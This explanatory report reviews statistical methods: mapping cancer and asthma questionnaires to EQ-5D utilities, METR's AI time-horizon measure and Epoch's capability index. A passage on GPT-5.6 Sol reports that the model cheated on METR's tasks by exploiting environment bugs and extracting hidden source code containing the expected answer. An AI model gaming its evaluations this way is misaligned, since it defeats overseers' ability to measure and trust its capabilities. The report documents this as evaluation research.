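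The first plot is the main check for an economic model that uses only group averages, but a model that simulates individual patients requires a mapping that passes both. *Mapping the EORTC QLQ-C30 to EQ-5D-3L in patients with breast cancer* (Gray, Hernandez Alava and Wailoo, 2021) makes the second comparison for a four-component ALDVMM. In the simulated data, 22.2% of observations were at full health, compared with 21.9% in the trial data. The simulated variance was 0.063, slightly below the trial's 0.069.

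The ISPOR guidance by Wailoo and colleagues also calls for several measures of fit, plots across the range of severity, and a model whose assumptions suit the data. NICE's Decision Support Unit has published guidance on mapping too. The MAPS statement is a checklist for reporting a mapping study, so a study can follow it and still use a poor model.

### How the models compare

The asthma study used answers from 856 people in six countries who said they had asthma, 852 of them with complete data. It mapped an asthma questionnaire to two utility measures, the five-level EQ-5D and the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3), which has eight dimensions including vision and hearing. The table shows the versions that Gray and colleagues preferred, along with a straight line:

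| Target measure | Model | Parameters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D, five-level | Straight line | 5 | 0.1471 |
| EQ-5D, five-level | ALDVMM, three components | 28 | 0.1439 |
| EQ-5D, five-level | Beta mixture, three components | 33 | 0.1430 |
| HUI3 | Straight line | 5 | 0.2121 |
| HUI3 | ALDVMM, four components | 39 | 0.2071 |
| HUI3 | Beta mixture, four components | 49 | 0.2067 |

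The flexible models reduce the typical error by only 2% to 3%. Even the best model for EQ-5D leaves about 71% of the variance unexplained. The stronger argument for the flexible models is that the straight line was wrong at the ends of the range, too high for people in poor health and too low for people in good health.

Adding a separate probability at the second-highest value, just below full health, improved the beta mixture's fit for HUI3, where almost 6% of respondents had that value. It did not help for EQ-5D, where very few did. Models that included the gap below full health did better for both measures, although the gap is only 0.049 wide for the five-level EQ-5D and 0.027 for HUI3.

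Two of the 15 data sets in the 2020 report by Hernández Alava and colleagues came from the asthma data. The others covered brain injury, breast cancer, heart disease, knee surgery and varicose veins. Sample sizes ranged from 852 to 136,327. The preferred mixtures always had three or four components, and severity of illness helped predict which component a patient belonged to.

The report compared the ALDVMM with the beta mixture on eight data sets, ranking the ALDVMM first on six and the beta mixture first on the two from the asthma study. Several of these comparisons were close, and the ALDVMM often ranked first because it was simpler. The report also concludes that linear regression always performs poorly, but it included linear regression in the comparison for only three of the 15 data sets. Its broader case against this method depends on the theoretical argument, the arthritis example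 and earlier studies.

Gray, Wailoo and Hernandez Alava (2018), in *Mapping the FACT-B Instrument to EQ-5D-3L in Patients with Breast Cancer*, tested the ALDVMM against response mapping, which predicts patients' EQ-5D answers instead of their utilities. They pooled 11,958 sets of answers from three trials in advanced breast cancer and excluded six from men. FACT-B is a breast cancer questionnaire with five subscales, and they ran each method once with the total score and once with the subscales. The ALDVMMs in the table have three components:

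| Predictor | Method | Typical error | Simulated patients at full health | Simulated patients below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | Response mapping | 0.1824 | 21.7% | 2.8% |
| Total score | ALDVMM | 0.1815 | 27.4% | 1.5% |
| Subscales | Response mapping | 0.1682 | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| Subscales | ALDVMM | 0.1631 | 27.6% | 1.4% |

In the real data, 27.6% of observations were at full health and 1.4% were below zero. The ALDVMM came closer to both figures than response mapping did, whichever predictor it used. However, the choice of predictor affected the typical error more than the choice of model did. Switching from the total score to the subscales reduced the error by 8% to 10%, while switching from response mapping to the ALDVMM reduced it by at most 3%. An analyst who has the subscales should use them, but published trials often report only the total.

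The group that developed the ALDVMM ran all of these comparisons. The 2021 breast cancer paper by Gray and colleagues cites Woodcock and Doble's study of cancer patients, which had more mixed results. In that study, two-part beta models did best overall, least squares did well for patients in good health, and mixtures did better for patients in poor health. These results support using mixtures when the decision depends on severely ill patients, but not in every case.

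### When few patients are severely ill

A large sample can still contain few severely ill patients. In the FACT-B data, only 172 of 11,952 observations had a utility below zero. An analyst should therefore check the error at each level of the questionnaire score, with a confidence interval around each observed average. The three-component model based on the total FACT-B score fitted closely except at the worst scores. Hernández Alava and colleagues note that the error there was within the 95% confidence interval. This is weak reassurance, because an interval based on so few patients is wide enough to include large errors.

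The average error can hide a failure at the severe end. In preoperative data from knee surgery patients, response mapping predicted poorly at both ends of the range, yet its summary statistics equalled those of the mixture models. Most patients were in the middle of the range, so they dominated the average.

In the trial behind the 2021 breast cancer paper, only 1% of responses reported extreme problems with mobility or self-care. Gray and colleagues suggest this is one reason the distribution from response mapping differed so much from the observed one.

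Sparse data also limit the number of components. Analysts usually decide with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), where lower values are better:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the maximised likelihood. In the asthma data, a fourth ALDVMM component for EQ-5D added 11 parameters and reduced −2·ln L by 28.4. The penalty for 11 parameters is 22 under AIC but 74 under BIC, so AIC was lower with four components and BIC was lower with three. Gray and colleagues chose three because the plots looked equally good.

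Neither criterion shows whether a small component at the severe end represents a few very ill patients or an accident of the sample. Hernández Alava and her co-authors accept such a component if the analyst judges it to be real. A model with too many parameters may also fail to converge. The asthma team tried a four-component beta mixture with separate probabilities at the top two EQ-5D values, but could fit it only after removing the asthma score as a predictor of component membership. The model's typical error was then 0.1474, slightly larger than the straight line's.

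Pooling studies adds severely ill patients only if some of the studies recruited them. One trial provided 89% of the FACT-B observations, and the other two provided the remaining 1,265. The combined data still had few patients at the worst scores.

Any remaining uncertainty should carry over into the economic model. The usual method is to draw a complete set of parameters at random from their estimated joint distribution, recalculate the predicted utilities, run the economic model, and repeat this many times. With an ALDVMM, the draws must include the standard deviations σ_c as well as the regression coefficients, because both affect the predicted average. If patients answered more than once, the analyst also has to adjust the standard errors for this. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the form of the model, so it understates the total uncertainty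 where there are few patients to test that form.

For the same reason, analysts should not use a mapping for patients much sicker than those in the data. The lowest EQ-5D utility in the asthma sample was −0.073, although the scale goes down to about −0.28. Nobody in the sample reported the worst level of self-care. A mixture model will still produce a prediction for such patients, and its built-in limits ensure that the prediction is a possible utility, but it may be far from the correct one.

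### What a flexible model cannot repair

A mapping works poorly if the two questionnaires measure different things. The asthma questionnaire has no direct question about pain, one of the five EQ-5D dimensions, and it omits vision, hearing, speech, dexterity and cognition, which HUI3 covers. Its correlations with the two utility measures were only 0.48 and 0.46 in absolute value, well below the 0.70 that Fayers and Hays require for linking. Adding components to the mixture model can change the shape of the curve, but it cannot recover information missing from the questionnaire. In arthritis, adding a pain score to the HAQ greatly improved predictions of EQ-5D.

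The breast cancer studies differ somewhat on how specific a questionnaire has to be. In the FACT-B data, the breast cancer symptom subscale strongly predicted pain and self-care, and Gray and colleagues concluded that analysts should not use general cancer questionnaires for these patients. Three years later, they mapped a general cancer questionnaire, the QLQ-C30, to EQ-5D in breast cancer patients and called the result reliable. Their preferred model explained about 59% of the variance in utility, compared with 48% for FACT-B, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the patients came from different trials. But the QLQ-C30 includes a pain scale, which suggests that whether a questionnaire covers the dimensions of the utility measure matters more than whether it was written for the disease.

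Inconsistent answers are another problem. Hernández Alava and colleagues examined arthritis patients who completed the three-level and five-level versions of EQ-5D in the same survey. They took pairs of patients in which one was unambiguously worse off on the three-level version and calculated how often the five-level version agreed. Agreement was well below 100% over much of the range and sometimes close to 50%, especially for pairs in poor health. Some of the failures were pairs that the five-level answers could not rank either way, and comparing utilities instead raised agreement by about 10 percentage points. Patients may have answered carelessly the second time, made random mistakes or understood the questions differently. For example, "confined to bed" in the three-level version is not quite the same as "unable to walk about" in the five-level version.

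The patients in the mapping data may also differ from those in the trial. The same report estimated the damage in a simulation based loosely on a trial of arthritis drugs. The new treatment added 0.080 QALYs at an extra cost of £1,500, or about £18,800 per QALY. The simulated analysts observed only the three-level EQ-5D and used a published mapping to the five-level version, estimated in a different population:

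| What the analyst uses | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| True five-level answers | 0.080 | £18,781 |
| Mapped answers, no reporting errors | 0.096 | £15,552 |
| Five-level answers with reporting errors | 0.080 | £18,688 |
| Mapped answers with reporting errors | 0.125 | £12,015 |

With no reporting errors, the mapped QALY total in the first trial arm was about 2% too low, but the difference between the arms was 20% too high. A small error in an arm's total can therefore come with a serious error in the difference between arms, which determines the decision. The sizes of these errors depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that reporting errors are at most one level on each question.

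Only new data can reveal a mismatch between populations. Some analysts fit a mapping to part of their sample and test it on the rest, but the ISPOR task force does not recommend doing this routinely. Both parts contain the same kinds of patients, so the test can detect overfitting but not whether the mapping fails in other populations. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer severely ill patients for fitting the model. A separate data set is a better test, but it has to contain both questionnaires, and the asthma team could not find one.

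The brain injury study in the 2020 report came closer. It mapped a clinical scale of disability to EQ-5D using registry data on 3,437 patients in Australia, then compared the predictions with patients' answers 24 months after injury. The fit was still very good, though the mapping slightly underpredicted EQ-5D values for people in good health. These answers came from the same registry, so the test showed that the mapping held later in recovery, but not that it would hold in another country or health system.

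## METR's time horizon: from success rates to the length of a job

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, makes up for the lack of paired data in AI evaluation by timing people on the same tasks it gives the systems. It uses both sets of results to calculate a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

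### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each nominally eight hours long. A program scores every task.

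The human times come from more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, most of them contractors, who worked a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves.

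Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated the human 50% horizon the same way as for the AI systems and got about 1.5 hours, although people were paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for abandoning a hard task and starting another.

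Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

P is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the logistic curve of item response theory with two changes. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the AI results, so ability is measured in minutes. It also fits a slope for each system instead of each item. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so that one large family cannot dominate the fit. To calculate confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random and recalculates the horizon.

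A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

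### A worked case: Claude Opus 4.5

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. The fitted curve has two parameters, so these two figures determine the whole curve.

At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Between the two horizons, task length grows by a factor of 289/27 = 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore ln 4 / 3.42, about 0.41 per doubling, which means that halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A success rate of 95% needs odds of 19 to 1. That takes ln 19 / 0.405 = 7.26 halvings from 289 minutes, which gives a 95% horizon of 1.9 minutes. The same calculation gives the whole curve:

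| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1.9 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow. Shortening the job from eight hours to one raises the predicted success rate only from 43% to 71%, so a small error in the measured success rates can move the horizon by hours.

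### Whether short tasks support a 95% horizon

The 95% horizon of about two minutes falls in a range with few tasks. Most of the single-step tasks in the original suite take between 2 and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues also observed a jump in success rates between the two groups, which a smooth curve cannot fit. Human times for short tasks are also hard to interpret. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

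Another plausible curve gives a very different 80% horizon. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so that the success rate falls exponentially with task length. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes and the 95% horizon 21 minutes. METR's 80% figure of 27 minutes is weak evidence against this, because it was read off the logistic curve, not measured separately. Thomas Kwa made the same point in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a system that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

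Measuring high success rates also requires many tasks. Suppose a suite had 20 independent tasks of about two minutes each. A system that truly solves 95% of such tasks would solve all 20 in 36% of evaluations and fail at least two in 26%. Kwa estimates that, to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to solve, no system could reach 99% on tasks of any length.

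METR does not publish 95% or 99% horizons. The two-minute figure above comes from the fitted curve, so it does not show that Opus 4.5 actually fails one in twenty two-minute tasks.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The new time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Its 95% interval narrowed to 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes, from 1 hour 49 minutes–20 hours 25 minutes.

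Changing the tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can happen whenever evaluators add tasks without a strict rule for choosing them.

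Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of system-task pairs, the system either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Five long tasks therefore provide little more than five yes-or-no results. A system that can solve half of all such tasks has a 19% chance of solving at least four of these five, and one that can solve 80% of them has a 26% chance of solving three or fewer.

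The intervals for the strongest systems are correspondingly wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration at that time could have been a statistical artefact, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because all systems face the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every estimate.

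Some later users of the data drop the unreliable values. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, fits its trend without models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This removes unreliable measurements, but it also excludes systems because they scored high, which tends to flatten the trend.

The shortage is mainly due to cost. One of the original authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Those were enough to show growth across several orders of magnitude, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, but too few to separate two systems that both solve nearly everything. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

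### The March 2026 correction

METR means to estimate h and β by maximising the likelihood L. Until 3 March 2026, its software instead maximised

10 · ln L − β²

The second term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. Alexander Barry explained the mistake for METR (2026) in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

An invented example shows why the error depended on the strength of the system. Suppose the data establish that a strong system solves 80% of one-hour tasks, but include few tasks near its horizon. If the true slope is 0.50 per doubling of task length, the system's curve falls to 50% at 6.8 hours. A slope of 0.45, which is 10% too shallow, puts that point at 8.5 hours and makes the horizon 24% too long. A weak system that solves 20% of one-hour tasks reaches 50% on shorter tasks, so the same change in slope lowers its horizon from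 8.8 minutes to 7.1. If a system has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, the horizon hardly changes, because those tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%.

METR effectively removed the penalty by replacing the 10 with 100,000. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The earlier models' 80% horizons changed more.

Barry then tested other choices that he considered just as reasonable. One problem is that AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. These unexpected failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task under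 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

Errors in the human times are another problem. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates because of regression to the mean, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. He estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

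His results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noisy task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

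The private-task figure is lower mainly because it leaves out the five RE-Bench tasks, which are public and on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the difference just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The noise correction is very uncertain, and he could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

All of these values fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Barry still regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty. But every alternative in the table lowers the estimate, so 12 hours looks closer to the top of the range of plausible analyses than to the middle. The version with one slope for all systems also best predicted results on unseen task families. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information.

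### Three horizons for one system

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

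| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

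METR considers none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research engineering contest.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

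The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. This holds well on average across METR's software tasks, but tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. A task's measured length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of their own code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI systems failed the task in all 30 attempts. The systems' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'.

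METR responds by interpreting the unit more narrowly. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can replace a day's work by an experienced employee. This makes the measure consistent but less useful to a manager who wants to know which of her team's jobs she can delegate to the system.

The relation can also fail in other kinds of work. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the systems process images poorly. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly follow the hours needed. Kwa says he still does not know why the two were uncorrelated.

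Kwa's main defence is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same and the forecast date for any milestone would move by only one doubling time. The defence is weaker if the error grows with task length. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most long tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

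### One slope for all lengths

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success are

α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability and f is a flexible curve that can never slope downwards. All systems share the same f and β. Their other model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. They fitted both to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A system therefore needs much less extra ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

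Both models predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch barely changes the latest estimates.

Kwa had already agreed in January that a more flexible curve would be better, but he told critics that METR had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters and wanted a method people could easily understand. Barry later tried flexible curves and found no improvement, but he fitted a separate curve to each system. Sharing one curve across systems overcomes the shortage of data, because every system's results help determine the curve's shape.

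Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities α from their fuller model. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched the fuller model's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of latent ability whose labels in minutes are wrong over part of the range. Fitting a better curve cannot show whether equal steps in that ability mean equal progress, which is the question behind the "no good y-axis" argument.

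### Tidy tasks, and the November 2026 update

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, whereas much real work involves vague goals, other people and changing circumstances. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They would expect a task like writing a good research paper to score between 9 and 15. For tasks of a given length, each extra point reduced the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

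They found no sign of slower progress on the messier tasks. Among tasks lasting under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This is evidence against the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks in the suite, but real work may still be messier than anything in it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

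METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

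Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for the strongest systems if people can complete enough of them under timed conditions, but the old scale may not extend to these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise faster or more slowly with human time beyond the present range. If so, a doubling from 20 to 40 hours would not represent the same gain in ability as a doubling from 2 to 4 hours.

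## Epoch's common scale for many benchmarks, and its links to human expertise

Epoch AI estimates a single capability number for each AI system from existing scores on dozens of benchmarks, so it doesn't have to time people on tasks, as METR does to calculate a time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes the method, and Epoch applies it to newer data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The number has no natural unit, so researchers have tried to interpret it by mapping it to METR's time horizons and to the test scores of human experts.

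### One curve for each benchmark

The method uses the two-parameter curve of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of capability.

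Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible system-benchmark pairs had no score. They used least squares to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a small penalty on large values. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

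### How overlap joins an easy test to a hard one

Suppose that three systems have taken two benchmarks, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Assume for now that both slopes are 1, and set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0. System A's score of 50% then puts it at 0. System B's 88% corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so B is at 2. On the hard benchmark, B's 27% has log-odds of −1, which puts that benchmark one unit above B, at 3. System C's 73% has log-odds of 1, so C is at 4.

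A and C have no test in common, yet the method places them four units apart. It also predicts the missing scores, 98% for C on the easy benchmark and 5% for A on the hard one.

The comparison depends entirely on system B's score on the hard benchmark. Without it, we would know only that C is one unit above that benchmark. C could be at 4 and the benchmark at 3, or C at 0.5 and the benchmark at −0.5, and both pairs would fit the data perfectly. The software would still return an answer, because a penalty on large values favours the pair closer to zero. The hard benchmark would then appear easier than the easy one, and C would appear weaker than B.

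Even one shared system is not enough to place C on the common scale when the hard benchmark's slope is unknown. With a slope of 2, B's score implies a difficulty of 2.5 and puts C at 3. With a slope of 0.5, the difficulty is 4 and C is at 6. Testing A on the hard benchmark could reveal the slope. A should score about 1% if the slope is 2, 5% if it is 1, and 12% if it is 0.5. But on a 50-question benchmark, 1% and 5% differ by only two correct answers.

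For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out every system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed the rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more systems got implausibly high or low capability estimates. The rule doesn't help with the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few systems have done well on these, and most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, and their estimates for them are also much less certain.

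### An S-curve or a clipped straight line

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

score = α(C − D), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Both versions have 253 free parameters. In tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest, the clipped line explained slightly more of the variance than the S-curve (86.8% against 86.4%). The S-curve did better on the information criteria AIC and BIC, by 18 points each. The typical error was about 10 percentage points with either curve, so the data give little reason to choose between them.

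The choice between the clipped line and the S-curve still affects the distances between systems. A rise from 90% to 95% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 55% on the clipped line, but 3.7 times as much on the S-curve. Stitching benchmarks together reduces the problem as long as every system has some scores in the middle range, where the two curves are similar, but the strongest systems may have few such scores.

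Neither curve can describe every benchmark. A system of ability 4 scores 56% on a benchmark with half its items at difficulty −2 and half at difficulty 6, like the one in the report's first worked example. An S-curve that matches the scores at abilities 2 and 6 predicts 63%. Item-level results would show the plateau between the two difficulties, but for many benchmarks only the average is available. Using averages also makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary, because a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

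### What fixes the index's units

Epoch has since changed the fitting procedure. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The model assumes that scores scatter around the S-curve according to a beta distribution, with the most scatter at 50%. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% would fall to about 4 points at 95%. To qualify for the index, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch has put them on a common range. This is stricter than the original rule because scores near the floor or ceiling no longer count toward qualifying.

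Epoch then converts the results to a scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. It does this separately for each set of plausible values, so the two anchors have no uncertainty. Any uncertainty about the true distance between them shows up in the other systems' scores instead. In the table for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 has 150 points and no interval, while Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57.

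Two benchmarks of equal difficulty show how much the slope matters. Both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points on Epoch's scale for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates systems near its difficulty level more sharply, but WeirdML is informative over a much wider range of capability.

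Epoch fits all systems and benchmarks together, so new results can shift a system's value even when its own scores have not changed. A mapping fitted to one edition of the index therefore needs refitting for the next.

### What the claim of linearity rests on

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI.

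The claim follows from the choice of an S-curve, which makes ten ECI points multiply a system's odds on a benchmark by the same factor wherever the system starts, about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. The clipped line predicts the scores about as well but would define equal steps differently, so the fit cannot show that ten points represent the same real gain everywhere. Lewis makes a similar objection and compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

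People's impressions don't clearly support the claim that the scale's units are equal, either. When Ho and colleagues included older systems, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about 0.6 units apart on the original scale and GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about 1 unit apart, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel more gradual, and that sparse data make the estimates for early systems unreliable. Either explanation could be right, but neither is independent evidence for equal units.

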